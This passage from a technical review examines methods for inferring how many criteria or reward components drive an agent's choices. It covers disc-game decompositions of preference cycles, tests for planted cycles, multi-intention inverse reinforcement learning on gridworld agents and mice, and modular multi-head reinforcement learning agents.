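x₁y₂ − x₂y₁.

In a disc game, each option is a point in the plane and beats the options less than half a turn counterclockwise from it around the origin, so three points spaced evenly around the origin form a cycle. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) notes that a disc game has no cycles if the smallest convex shape containing all the points does not contain the origin.

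The nonzero eigenvalues of a skew-symmetric table come in pairs, ±iω. Each pair corresponds to one disc game, and ω² measures how much of the table that game accounts for. The table's rank equals its number of nonzero eigenvalues, so the number of disc games is half the rank. In practice, analysts count only the disc games they need to reach a chosen accuracy. Some preference models for training language models, such as the one in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), use the same algebra.

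For the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the table is:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The table's eigenvalues are 0 and ±i√3, so it counts as one disc game. The majority-vote robot, the slack robot and the lottery player all have this same table, apart from the labels of the options, although they have three, two and one criteria respectively. The method therefore counts cyclic patterns rather than criteria.

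A table with no cycle can still give a count of one disc game. For three options with pairwise advantages a, b and c, the eigenvalues are 0 and ±i√(a² + b² + c²), whatever the signs, so an error-free ranking has the same eigenvalues as a cycle with advantages of the same sizes. More generally, any table of rating differences has rank 2, however many options it covers, and so counts as one disc game. The analyst has to remove the ranking part before counting, which reduces the count for such a table to zero.

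Removing the ranking part does not help much when the table records only wins and losses. If an agent never errs and never ties, the count, which is half the table's rank, equals half the number of options, rounded down. With an even number of options, the table's determinant is an odd whole number, so it cannot be zero and the table has full rank. An agent choosing among fifty options gets a count of 25 whether it has one criterion or fifty. If it follows a single strict ranking, removing the ranking part lowers the count only to 24.

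### Four games

Strang, Sewell and colleagues tested the method on a five-move version of rock-paper-scissors, in which each move beats two others and loses to two. The rules contain two interlocking cycles, each of which includes all five moves. They generated a population of strategies that mix the moves at random and calculated the expected result of every match. They got two disc games, one arranging the moves as a pentagon and the other as a star.

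Any five-option table without ties gives two disc games, so finding two here does not show that the method recovered the count. A strict ranking of five options has the same eigenvalues as this game (0, ±3.08i and ±0.73i). The game and the ranking differ in the size of the cyclic part, which is 100% of the table for the game and 20% for the ranking.

The number of disc games counted also depends on the accuracy threshold. For the five moves themselves, the larger disc game accounts for 95% of the table, so an analyst who required at least 90% accuracy would count one. If the designer had kept only one of the two cycles and made the remaining pairs ties, the larger disc game would account for 72%, and the same analyst would count two.

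Kuhn poker is a simplified form of poker in which each player has one card and there is one round of betting. Bluffing works against players who believe it but loses to players who call. Strang and colleagues trained a neural network until it played close to optimally, sampled many strategies similar to the network's, and compared them in pairs. With three cards in the deck, the first four disc games accounted for 49%, 30%, 12% and 8% of the table of pairwise results. In each of the first two, four styles of play formed a cycle, and the styles differed in how honestly players bet and how much they trusted their opponents.

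As the deck grew from 3 to 13 cards, the number of probabilities needed to describe a strategy rose from 12 to 52, but the number of disc games needed for 90% accuracy rose only from three to five. The number of disc games therefore does not simply reflect the size of the game. But nobody specified in advance how many trade-offs Kuhn poker contains, so these counts can't be checked against a true number.

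In Blotto, two players each divide 75 troops among three zones. The larger force in each zone takes it, and the player with more zones wins. This is the majority-vote rule with three criteria, one for each zone. Strang and colleagues needed three disc games, matching the number of criteria, to reproduce about 80% of the table, but they needed six for about 90% and twelve for at least 95%.

The first three disc games do not correspond to the three zones either. The first contrasts allocations that focus on one zone, two zones or all three. For example, (70, 0, 5) beats (38, 37, 0), which beats (25, 25, 25), which beats (70, 0, 5). In the second, (50, 25, 0) beats (25, 0, 50), which beats (0, 50, 25), which beats (50, 25, 0). The third contains a similar cycle among the mirror images of these allocations.

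Even this description is partly arbitrary. Exchanging two zones does not change the rules, so the disc games come in sets of three with the same eigenvalue. The analyst can mix the games within a set in infinitely many ways that fit the table equally well. Strang and colleagues expect such exact symmetry to be rare outside toy examples. But agents with known reward components are often toy examples, and an experimenter who gives every criterion equal weight may create this problem by accident.

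Strang and colleagues also analyzed a version in which the zones are worth 1, 2 and 4 points. Whoever takes the most valuable zone wins, and if that zone is tied, the second most valuable decides. This priority rule ranks all the allocations, so there are no cycles. Two disc games reproduced 95% of the table, but higher accuracy would take many more. They acknowledge that the number of disc games overstates this game's complexity, because the later ones only refine the first.

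The most realistic test used battles between 735 Pokemon, the creatures of a video game series. The data contained 50,000 battles, which cover less than a fifth of the possible pairs. Strang and colleagues filled in the rest by logistic regression, so the table partly reflects the regression's assumptions. They interpreted the first four disc games as follows:

| Disc game | Interpretation |
|---|---|
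| 1 | Faster Pokemon beat slower ones, with no cycle |
| 2 | Types form cycles, such as water, fire and grass |
| 3 | A small correction to the effect of speed |
| 4 | Each generation of Pokemon beats the one before, and the pattern wraps around |

The designers' rules give each type an advantage over certain others. When Strang and colleagues averaged the second disc game by type, the result looked very similar to a published chart of these advantages, although they report no numerical measure of agreement. Identity is recovered better here than in the other three games, but disc games and attributes still do not match one to one, because speed takes up two disc games and generation affects both the second and the fourth.

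To interpret the results, the researchers also needed a list of attributes. They colored the points by speed, type and generation and looked for patterns. With an opaque language model, an analyst would have to guess which attributes to try.

### How correlation suppresses cycles

*The Network HHD* also calculates how large the cyclic part should be on average. Suppose each option has traits drawn independently from the same distribution, and some rule turns the traits of two options into an advantage. Let ρ be the correlation between A's advantage over B and A's advantage over C. With m options and a complete table, the expected share of the cyclic part is

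(1 − 2ρ)(1 − 2/m).

The correlation ρ lies between 0 and ½. Under a weighted sum, it is ½ because an option with a high score does well against every opponent, and the cyclic part is zero for any number of traits. In rock-paper-scissors with equally common moves, ρ is 0 because a move's result against one random opponent doesn't help predict its result against the next.

Strang and colleagues simulated options with 1 to 25 traits under two rules, where either the trait with the largest difference or the trait with the smallest difference decided the contest. Adding traits lowered ρ under both rules, making the tables more cyclic, but ρ was lower under the smallest-difference rule. Under the largest-difference rule, ρ fell more slowly when extreme trait values were fairly common, because an option with one extreme trait competed on that trait against nearly every other option. An analyst therefore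 cannot infer the number of criteria from the size of the cyclic part without also knowing the rule and the distribution of traits.

If every entry in the table is independent noise, the expected cyclic share is 1 − 2/m, where m is the number of items. Chawla and colleagues used 50 items in each task, which gives an expected share of 96%. Sampling error therefore inflates the cyclic part much more than the ranking part, so an analyst needs a statistical test to tell whether the cyclic part is more than noise.

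### Finding planted cycles

*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) presents a test that fits a score to each item, adds up the squared differences between the observed and predicted advantages, and checks whether the total is larger than noise alone would produce. The test is designed for graded comparisons, which record how strongly one item beats another.

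One simulation had two overlapping three-way cycles built into a set of 30 items, with 10 comparisons per pair. The paper's test detected the cycles 82% of the time. A classical test by Kendall and Smith, which counts three-way cycles in the majority choices, detected them 8% of the time, barely above the 5% expected by chance. A version of the classical test adapted to graded comparisons detected them 50% of the time.

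A test can detect cycles more often if it targets the right ones. With three planted cycles of half the strength, a standard F-test for those cycles detected them 71% of the time, compared with 37% for the new test. But when the cycles had full strength and the F-test targeted the wrong ones, its detection rate was 35%, compared with 99.6% for the new test. Singh and Davidov also prove that their test, which does not use the cycles' locations, cannot detect the cyclic part in very large tables if the number of planted cycles grows more slowly than the number of items.

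The test's 5% false-alarm rate applies to agents whose average advantages are exact differences between scores. An agent that has one strict ranking but reports every preference as equally strong does not meet this condition, so the test would flag it given enough data.

In their work on modeling cyclicality, Singh and Davidov also try to identify the cycles. They look for the smallest set of three-way cycles whose sum describes the cyclic part. They need such a set because the cycles overlap. For instance, a cycle among B, C and D is also a combination of the three other three-way cycles among A, B, C and D. They first test which pairs have a nonzero cyclic part, then add the three-way cycles in which all three pairs passed that test. They include other cycles only if the model still fits poorly.

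With 20 items and 30 comparisons per pair, the procedure selected almost exactly the right number of cycles in all three simulated scenarios. The LASSO, a standard method for choosing among many possible terms, selected four to seven times too many. With fewer comparisons, the new procedure still selected about the right number of cycles, but often the wrong ones. In one scenario, the smallest set of cycles was not unique, and Singh and Davidov checked only whether the selected cycles could reproduce the true cyclic part.

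Real data can be far sparser. In the 2022–23 English Premier League season, each pair of soccer teams met only twice. The LASSO found no cycles in the results, and Singh and Davidov's procedure found three.

These simulations come close to the validation needed for criterion counting, since the experimenters built in a known answer and scored both its number and its content. But they built in cycles, not criteria, and there can be far more cycles than criteria. Makhijani and Ugander show that a majority vote over three attributes is enough to produce long cycles. If a cycle runs through n options and no pair ties, those options contain at least n − 2 three-way cycles.

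## Gridworld agents that switch between two goals

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that best explains an agent's actions from recordings of the agent acting in an environment, called trajectories. Multi-intention versions infer several reward functions, called intentions, instead of one, on the assumption that different trajectories, or different parts of one trajectory, served different goals. Much of this work aims to explain animal behavior, and researchers usually test methods on simulated agents with known rewards before applying them to animals.

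### Fitting several reward functions

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) presents hierarchical inverse Q-learning. The method assumes that the agent has K reward functions and pursues one at a time. Before each step the agent may switch, with probabilities that depend only on the active reward function, so the sequence of active reward functions is a Markov chain. The observer sees the actions but not which reward function is active, which makes the full model a hidden Markov model.

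Under a given reward function, the agent picks action *a* in state *s* with probability proportional to *e*^Q(*s*, *a*), where Q(*s*, *a*) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. The agent therefore usually takes good actions but sometimes makes mistakes.

The fitting procedure, expectation-maximization, alternates between two steps. Starting from a guess at the rewards and switching probabilities, the program calculates the probability that each reward function was active at each moment, given the actions before and after it. It then re-estimates the switching probabilities, along with each reward function from the moments assigned to it. The result can depend on the initial guess, so Zhu and colleagues ran each fit from ten random starting points. They kept the fit that best predicted the held-out trajectories, which makes their reported accuracy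 somewhat optimistic.

Unlike isolated pairwise choices, trajectories show the order in which actions happened. If goals persist, neighboring actions probably served the same one. This would separate the two agents in Zhang and colleagues' counterexample on identifying mixtures. They have the same pairwise choice rates, but one always ranks A and B together and the other ranks them at opposite ends. Suppose an experimenter asks each agent to choose between A and C, then between B and C, and the agent's ranking stays the same for both questions. The first agent will pick both A and B, or neither, 82% of the time, and the second will do so 18% of the time.

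The method's dependence on order also limits which reward components it can count. When the state is the pair on offer, one reward function is enough for the majority-vote robot and the slack robot, as Skalse and Abate's point about single rewards implies. One is enough even for the robot that draws a new component for every choice, because the method also allows for noisy choices. A second reward function improves the fit only if the agent's actions depend on something in the past that the state doesn't include.

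An agent with one goal and a memory can meet that condition. Suppose a robot earns a single reward for each completed round trip between two stations. It heads for one station, then the other. If the state records only its location, two reward functions will fit its path better than one. This robot would be a good single-criterion control for the method.

### A grid agent that gives up

Zhu and colleagues' known agent moves on a 5×5 grid, where 90% of its actions have the intended effect. It starts each episode in one corner, following a "goal" policy that heads for the opposite corner. A second policy, "abandon", heads back to the start. Each time the agent hits a barrier, it has a 30% chance of switching policy. If the episode is still running at the eighth step, the agent has a 50% chance of switching to "abandon". The researchers generated 1,024 trajectories.

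They scored each recovered reward by its value error, the mean squared difference between each square's value under the true policy and its value under the policy implied by the recovered reward. Both values were calculated from the true reward. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning with two reward functions had an error of 5.58 for "goal" and 6.39 for "abandon". The method's estimate of how likely the agent was to be in "abandon" at each step closely matched the truth.

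*Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, by Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, introduced the rival method, which treats the reward at each moment as a weighted sum of a few "goal maps" and assumes that the weights drift smoothly. At its best setting, it recovered "goal" with an error of 2.97, much lower than that of Zhu and colleagues' method, but it failed to learn "abandon" properly. It overestimated the probability of "abandon" early in the episode and underestimated it after the eighth step. Letting the weights change faster made little difference.

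A wrong assumption about switching can therefore make a method recover one criterion well and almost entirely miss another. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of this assumption, because Zhu and colleagues' method predicted the agent's actions better than the rival method even with a single reward function. They attribute this to a more exact way of solving for the reward.

The experiment barely tests whether the method can recover the number of intentions, because the researchers fitted only one or two, so it could not have returned three. The simulation also had no agent with a single goal, so it provides no estimate of how often the method finds a second goal that isn't there.

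### Known agents that suit one method

Ashwood and colleagues had tested their own method on an agent that matched its assumptions. On another 5×5 grid, the reward for a "water" square gradually fell over 50 steps while the reward for a "home" square rose. From 160 trajectories, the method accurately recovered both reward maps and their changing weights. But it predicted held-out trajectories equally well with two and three maps. The researchers focused on two so that they could compare the result with the true maps and weights, which isn't possible for an agent whose reward components are unknown.

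Their model also doesn't determine a unique set of maps, because it computes rewards by adding weighted maps together. A "home plus water" map and a "home minus water" map, with suitable weights, produce exactly the same rewards as separate maps for home and water.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested Zhu and colleagues' method on an agent that also alternates between home and water. Here, water gives a reward only once per visit, so the reward depends on the previous square as well as the current one. The agent is also more likely to switch goals after reaching water or home. Ke and colleagues compared models with and without each kind of dependence, and only the model with both recovered the rewards accurately. Zhu and colleagues' method, which has neither, was less accurate and less consistent at identifying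 which goal was active.

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, gave the grid agent a hidden frustration counter. Each barrier raises the probability of switching by 15 percentage points, up to 90%, and a switch resets the counter. Their method replaces the Markov chain with a small recurrent neural network that can remember earlier steps. These are the average absolute value errors:

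| Method | Reward functions | "Goal" | "Abandon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 2 | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| Hierarchical inverse Q-learning | 2 | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| Inverse Q-learning with one reward | 1 | 2.06 | 6.74 |

Sheng and colleagues write that their method had the lowest error for both goals, but in their table the single-reward method recovers "goal" best. For "abandon", the recurrent network's error is only 17% lower than the error of a model with no separate "abandon" reward, although the improvement is larger at the starting square. Yet the recurrent network predicted held-out actions best. So a model can have the right number of reward functions and make the best predictions while recovering one of the rewards poorly.

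### From the grid to real mice

Zhu and colleagues next analyzed recordings of mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes. One group of ten mice was thirsty and could find water at one node. The other ten had free access to water beforehand. Ashwood and colleagues had selected 200 trajectories from the first group and 207 from the second for their similarity. Zhu and colleagues used these trajectories to fit models with one to four intentions.

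They chose the number of intentions with the Bayesian information criterion, which favored two in both groups. In the thirsty mice, one intention led to the water and the other back to the entrance. In the other group, one led around the labyrinth and the other to the entrance. Ashwood and colleagues had found similar pairs of maps in the same trajectories. Because the two methods make different assumptions and the location of the water is known, their agreement is evidence that they identified the mice's goals correctly. It is weaker evidence that there are two intentions, because both teams analyzed trajectories selected to resemble one another.

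Ke et al. and Sheng et al. instead used long recordings of the thirsty mice, cut into 238 trajectories of 500 steps. Both report three intentions: water, home and exploration. The number of intentions reported for the same animals rose from two to three when the data selection and models changed.

In another experiment, nine mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. Once a mouse was reliably choosing correctly, the experimenters switched the spouts. The information criterion allowed either two or three intentions, and Zhu and colleagues chose three partly because they were easier to interpret biologically:

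| Intention | Typical behavior | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Stays after a reward, switches after an error | 86% |
| Disengaged | Stays after a reward, chooses at random after an error | 64% |
| Exploration | Always switches | 56% |

These are probably not three separate criteria. A mouse that wants only water could show all three patterns, and the second differs from the first mainly in having more noise after errors. Zhu and colleagues argue that setting the number of intentions by hand lets researchers decide how finely to distinguish them. That is reasonable for describing behavior, but it means the number is partly the researchers' choice.

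### Choosing the number with an information criterion

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

BIC = −2 log L + *p* log T,

where L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, *p* is the number of adjustable parameters and T is the number of observations. The analyst fits models with different numbers of intentions and takes the one with the lowest value.

Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017), in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, tested this on simulated animals with exactly two hidden states, such as resting and traveling. They generated 100 data sets of 5,000 step lengths for each of several scenarios and fitted simple hidden Markov models with two to five states. The table shows how often BIC favored each number:

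| Feature that the fitted model leaves out | Two states | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Outliers in 0.5% of the data | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| Switching rates that vary with the time of day | 14% | 84% | 2% |
| Differences between individuals | 79% | 15% | 6% |
| Switching that depends on how long a state has lasted | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Switching that depends on the previous two states | 2% | 98% | 0% |
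| Step lengths that drift within a state | 5% | 95% | 0% |

With a correct model, BIC always selected the correct number of states. With most of the incorrect models, it usually added a state that made up for the missing feature. The older Akaike criterion, which penalizes parameters less, selected too many states in 63% of runs even with the correct model. A third criterion, which favors clearly separate states, did much better here, but it performs poorly when the true states overlap. *Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models*, a 2024 paper on animal movement, proposes a two-penalty method that identified the correct number of states more often than the Akaike criterion or BIC when the model was wrong.

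These results apply to the grid agents because neither switches goals as a simple Markov chain does. The first agent's switches depend on barriers and the clock, and the frustrated agent's depend on a counter. BIC might well favor three or more intentions for both agents. Refitting the existing simulations with up to five intentions would test this and take little effort.

The number of intentions selected also depends on the amount of data. In the labyrinth, each additional reward function has 508 values, one for each of four actions at each of 127 nodes. Ashwood and colleagues' selected trajectories contain about 4,000 decisions. If all 508 values count as parameters, BIC would favor a third intention only if it raised the average log-likelihood per decision by about 0.5. In Sheng and colleagues' much larger data set, a third intention raised it by 0.11, and by the same rough calculation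 BIC would favor at least four intentions. The finding of two intentions may therefore partly reflect a shortage of data.

Predictive accuracy did not settle the number of intentions either. In Sheng and colleagues' labyrinth fits, accuracy on held-out data improved up to six intentions, the most they tried, though the gains were smaller after three. In their analysis of people operating a robot arm, accuracy also rose up to six, with no sign of leveling off. They presented four intentions for the robot arm because the segments became too short to interpret with five or more. These four (approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling) look more like phases of one task than separate criteria.

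### Inferring an unknown number

Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the number of intentions change during fitting. They assume that each trajectory has a single intention throughout. When the program reconsiders one of M trajectories, the prior probability of assigning it to an existing intention is

(number of other trajectories with that intention) / (M − 1 + α),

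and the prior probability of creating a new intention is α / (M − 1 + α). The program combines these with how well each intention explains the trajectory, and deletes any intention left without trajectories.

They tested two versions of the method on three kinds of grid, one 8×8 and two 32×32. The main comparisons used three true reward functions, and both versions had lower value errors than earlier methods. A further test on one of the larger grids varied the true number of reward functions from one to six. Versions that assumed a fixed number, either two or five, did worse when that number was wrong, while the adaptive versions were less sensitive to the true number.

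However, the researchers scored these tests by value error and reported the inferred number of intentions only for agents with three intentions, in a test that varied α. The inferred number rose with α, and value error was lowest for α between 0.5 and 1. With the 48 trajectories in that test, the expected number of intentions under the prior alone is about 2.9 at α = 0.5 and 4.5 at α = 1. The prior's expected number was therefore already fairly close to the true three at the best settings, and finding those settings required the true rewards.

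The three intentions on the larger grids happen to form a preference cycle when pooled. Each assigns the values 5, 0 and −10 to three kinds of square. The rankings, from best to worst, are 1, 3, 2; 3, 2, 1; and 2, 1, 3. Two of the three put kind 1 above kind 3, two put 3 above 2, and two put 2 above 1. Isolated pairwise choices from this group would therefore look like those of the random-component robot. With all six possible intentions in equal numbers, every choice rate would be 50%. Even then, trajectories contain information that could separate the intentions, because they keep each agent's actions together.

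*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) notes that most multi-intention methods work only with discrete states. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, handle simulated robots with continuous movements. Their program groups trajectories by similarity of movement, without being given the number of groups, and then learns a reward for each group. They trained three or six policies per robot and recorded 100 trajectories from each policy.

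For three of the five robots, the groups matched the trained policies perfectly. An earlier method, which needs the number of groups in advance, was also tried on one of these, a hopping robot with three policies. Its agreement with the true groups, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 1.00 with the number set to three, 0.58 at six and 0.42 at twelve.

For a robot arm with six trained policies, Mone and colleagues' program found twelve groups. It split each policy into two, one with the elbow bent upward and one with it downward. The true reward depended only on the distance from the fingertip to the target, so an analyst who took each group for a separate criterion would have counted every goal twice. The researchers count the result as a success because the program found a real difference in behavior.

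## Agents with a separate network head for each reward

Some agents have a separate network, or a separate output ("head") on a shared network, for each reward component, and combine the components only when they make a choice. An experimenter can switch off one component and see whether a preference cycle disappears.

### One network for each need

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) simulated an agent with four bodily needs. Each need has a level that starts at 0.5, falls by 0.004 at every step, and has a target of 5. A different resource raises each level, and each resource is concentrated in a different corner of a grid. If the agent stays where one resource is plentiful, its other three levels fall. The agent sees its own levels and the resources in the 3×3 block of squares around it, and it moves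 one square at a time.

The agent has a separate Q-network for each need, which estimates the long-run value of each action. Each network's reward is the decrease in the squared distance between its need's level and 5. The agent adds the four estimates for each direction and moves in the direction with the largest sum, apart from occasional random moves.

Dulberg and colleagues compared this modular agent with a single Q-network that had the same number of adjustable parameters, about 1.09 million, and one reward covering all four needs. Each agent learned during a single run of 30,000 steps. The single network did better when it first explored at random for a long period, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent did as well as the best single networks even when this period lasted one step. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the modules provide exploration for each other, since a module still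 learns from the places the agent visits when other modules determine where it goes.

Halfway through some of the runs, one level was fixed at 20, a value neither agent had encountered. The modular agent kept its other three levels stable, but the single-network agent's other levels were badly disturbed and did not clearly recover.

The architecture may not be the only reason for this difference, because the two agents had different reward formulas. The single network's reward was the fall in the square root of the summed fourth powers of the four distances. A level fixed at 20 is 15 away from its target, so it adds 15⁴, or 50,625, and dominates the sum. If one other need is 1 away from its target and the rest are on target, fixing the level at 20 cuts the single network's reward for a small improvement in that need by a factor of about 225. The modular agent's rewards for the other needs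 do not change. A fairer comparison would use a single network rewarded with the plain sum of the four modular rewards.

A longer study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found that modular agents also coped well with changing environments and with more needs. Modular agents are therefore convenient for testing whether a method recovers the number of needs, because an experimenter can build the same agent with two, four or eight.

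### Heads on a shared network

van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, put the separate estimates on heads of one network. In their test, an agent collects fruit on a 10×10 grid with ten possible fruit locations, five of which contain fruit in any episode. The network has one head for each location, and the agent acts on the sum of the heads. It learned much better than an identical network trained on the total reward.

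The designer chooses the number of heads, and van Seijen and colleagues note that a reward can be divided in infinitely many ways. It is debatable whether the fruit agent has ten criteria or just one, eating fruit. For one version of the agent, an observer could not tell from its choices even in principle. Each head in this version estimates the reward that would follow if the agent moved at random after the current action. Van Seijen and colleagues prove that these estimates add up to what a single head would learn from the total reward. Apart from learning errors, agents with one head and with ten would therefore make the same choices in every situation. This version also performed best on the fruit task, so good performance does not show that the heads can be detected from behavior.

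In the standard version, each head's value estimates are based on the agent doing what is best for that head from the next step on. This can stop the combined agent from ever collecting a reward. Suppose an agent at a junction can wait or walk down one of three corridors, each with a fruit two steps away, and a reward loses 10% of its value with each step of delay. Walking toward a fruit is worth 0.9 to that fruit's head and 0.729 to each of the other two, for a total of 2.358. Waiting is worth 0.81 to every head, for a total of 2.43, so the agent waits. The totals are the same at the next step, so it never reaches a fruit. An experimenter would see no preference between the fruits, even though each head gives its highest value to walking toward its own fruit.

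Alternatively, every head can learn the value of what the agent will actually do. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) gives the formulas for both approaches, which differ only in whether each head or the sum of the heads determines the next action. Learning about the agent's actual behavior avoids the endless waiting, but it makes head removal harder to interpret, because each remaining head would still predict its reward as if the removed head influenced what happens next.

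*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and Devlic, 2022) adds a separate value estimate for each reward component to actor-critic algorithms, in which one network chooses the actions and another evaluates them. It also introduces a measure of how much each component influences the agent's decisions, which an experimenter could use to decide what to test first. But switching off a value head after training would not change the agent's choices, because the network that chooses actions no longer uses the value estimates. The experimenter would have to train the agent further without that component.

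### When the agent cycles

If an agent chooses by adding up its heads' estimates, each option has a fixed total while the agent's needs stay the same, so its preferences cannot cycle. This assumes that no head's estimate for one option depends on the other option on offer. In a grid, an estimate might depend on the other option, because an agent that goes to A first could still go to B afterwards. Ending the episode once the agent reaches either option removes this problem.

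When needs change between questions, the same agent can produce a cycle. Suppose an agent has needs for water, food and salt, and three meals supply these amounts:

| Meal | Water | Food | Salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

As in Dulberg and colleagues' modular agent, each head values a meal by how much it reduces the squared deficit in its own need. For simplicity, the heads ignore later rewards. The agent starts with deficits of 9, 9 and 8. Meal A would cut the water deficit from 9 to 6, so the water head values it at 81 − 36 = 45. The food and salt heads value it at 32 and 15, for a total of 92. The agent eats each meal it chooses, which changes its deficits before the next question:

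| Question | Deficits (water, food, salt) | Totals | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 9, 9, 8 | 92 and 90 | A |
| B or C | 6, 7, 7 | 68 and 66 | B |
| C or A | 5, 4, 5 | 44 and 42 | C |

The agent has chosen A over B, B over C and C over A without making an error. The three meals together reduced each deficit by 6. If the deficits grow by 6 before the next round, the agent will repeat the cycle, so the experimenter cannot find the cause by asking the same questions in the same order. Changing the order does reveal the cause. If the agent chooses first between C and A, then between B and C, and finally between A and B, its choices follow the ranking A, B, C.

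An agent with one need can also choose in a cycle if it dislikes having too much. Suppose it needs only water, has a deficit of 8, and can choose between drinks A, B and C, which supply 5, 3 and 1. It takes A over B, which leaves a deficit of 3. It then takes B over C because B removes the deficit exactly. With no deficit left, it takes C over A because C overshoots by only 1. A cycle that depends on changing needs is therefore not evidence of several criteria, and this agent would make a good single-criterion control.

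One form of winner-take-all combines the heads differently, by choosing the option with the highest value from any single head. With the starting deficits, the highest value is 45 for meal A, 45 for B and 39 for C. Each meal again has a fixed score, so there is no cycle unless the needs change.

W-learning, which Mark Humphrys developed in the 1990s, gives control to the head that would lose most if the agent did not follow it. When there are two options, this is the head whose values for them differ most. With the starting deficits, the water head rates A 28 higher than B, while the food and salt heads each rate B 13 higher than A, so the agent takes A. Likewise, the food head makes it take B over C, and the salt head makes it take C over A. The agent's choices form this cycle even if its needs do not change.

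### Interventions and their predicted results

An experimenter who observed one of these cycles could intervene in several ways. The predictions below come from calculating what four agents would do. The first is the summed agent with three needs, and the second is the agent that needs only water. Both agents' needs change as they eat or drink. The third is the W-learning agent. The fourth sums its three heads' values and adds 5 points to whichever meal the experimenter lists first. The experimenter lists A before B, B before C, and C before A, so the bonus produces a cycle. The third and fourth agents start every question with the same deficits.

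| Intervention | Summed heads, changing needs | One head, changing need | W-learning | Order bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cycle | Cycle | Cycle | Cycle |
| Hold all needs at their starting values | A, B, C | A, B, C | Cycle | Cycle |
| Switch off the water head | B, C, A | No preferences | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| Double the water head's values | A, C, B | Cycle | A, C, B | A, C, B |
| Keep the water deficit at zero | B, C, A | C, B, A | B, C, A | B, C, A |
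| List each pair in the opposite order | Cycle | Cycle | Cycle | Reverse cycle |

No published study appears to have run these tests on an agent with a preference cycle. The closest is Dulberg and colleagues' experiment with the level fixed at 20, but they measured how well the agent maintained its other needs, not how it chose between pairs of options.

In this example, removing the water head breaks both a cycle that comes from several criteria and one that comes from order bias, so it doesn't distinguish between them. With all the heads in place, the meals' totals are only 2 points apart because the heads' opposing scores nearly cancel out. Without the water head, the totals are at least 9 points apart, which is more than the bonus can overcome. The order-bias cycle would survive if the bonus were 30 points. The experimenter should therefore reverse the listing order before removing any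 heads.

Holding the needs fixed distinguishes cycles caused by changing needs from cycles caused by the combining rule, but it does not show how many criteria there are. Doubling one head's values is a better test of that. Multiplying a head's values by a positive number can change the agent's choices if it has several heads, but not if that head is the only influence on them. The multiplier has to be large enough to have an effect. Multiplying the water head's values by 1.5, for example, would break the summed agent's cycle but not the W-learning agent's.

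Switching off each head in turn also helps identify the criteria behind the agent's rankings. In the summed agent, removing the water head leaves the ranking B, C, A; removing the food head leaves C, A, B; and removing the salt head leaves A, B, C. Since the experimenter knows which reward trained each head, they can attribute each change in the ranking to a particular reward. But the test finds only criteria that distinguish the options on offer. If the agent also had a head for warmth and all three meals were equally warm, removing that head would not change the ranking.

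Keeping a need satisfied is similar to switching off its head, but doesn't require access to the network. The effects differ because the head for a fully met need still makes options that supply too much less likely to be chosen. A trained network may also give unreliable estimates for need levels it has rarely encountered. Dulberg and colleagues' networks each receive all four levels as input, so an unusual level of one need could make the estimates for the other three less reliable.

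### Estimating the weights from behavior

An observer without access to the heads can try to estimate how much each one matters from the agent's movements. Modular inverse reinforcement learning does this when the observer already knows the possible criteria. Rothkopf and Ballard (2013), in *Modular inverse reinforcement learning for visuomotor behavior*, tested it on a simulated walker with three tasks: staying on a sidewalk, approaching targets and avoiding obstacles. They first calculated the value of every action for each task as if that task's reward were 1. This left only the three weights unknown, and these add up to 1.

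Rothkopf and Ballard assume the same kind of noisy choice as hierarchical inverse Q-learning, but with the weighted sum in place of a single Q-value. They look for the weights that make the observed actions most probable. Small amounts of data can be enough because each task has only 121 states, compared with more than 1.7 million for all combinations of the three.

Rothkopf and Ballard tried every combination of weights in steps of 0.1, with 100 simulations for each. The root-mean-square error in the estimated weights was about 0.1 for most combinations and never above 0.3. With a penalty that favors small weights, the error was below 0.15 for almost all combinations. Always guessing that the three weights are equal would give an error of about 0.27 over the same combinations. The penalized result is somewhat optimistic, because they chose the penalty strength that brought the estimates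 closest to the true weights, which an observer of an agent with unknown weights could not do.

The formula they used to fit the weights also contains a mistake. Calculating the probability of an action requires adding up the scores of all the available actions after combining the tasks. They instead calculate a probability for each task separately and multiply the results, which gives the probability that independent choices, one per task, would all be that action. Suppose there are two tasks and two actions, where the first action is worth 1 on the first task and 0 on the second, and the second action is worth the reverse. Each action should have a probability of 50%, but the formula gives about 20%. This may account for some of the error in the estimates.

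Some of the simulated walkers ignored either the targets or the obstacles, so their true weight for that task was zero. The error in these cases was below 0.08. This is encouraging for recovering the number of reward components, but Rothkopf and Ballard do not report how often the method correctly identified a task as absent or wrongly ruled out one that was present. If a walker also cared about staying in the shade, the method would have to attribute the resulting movements to the other three tasks or to noise.

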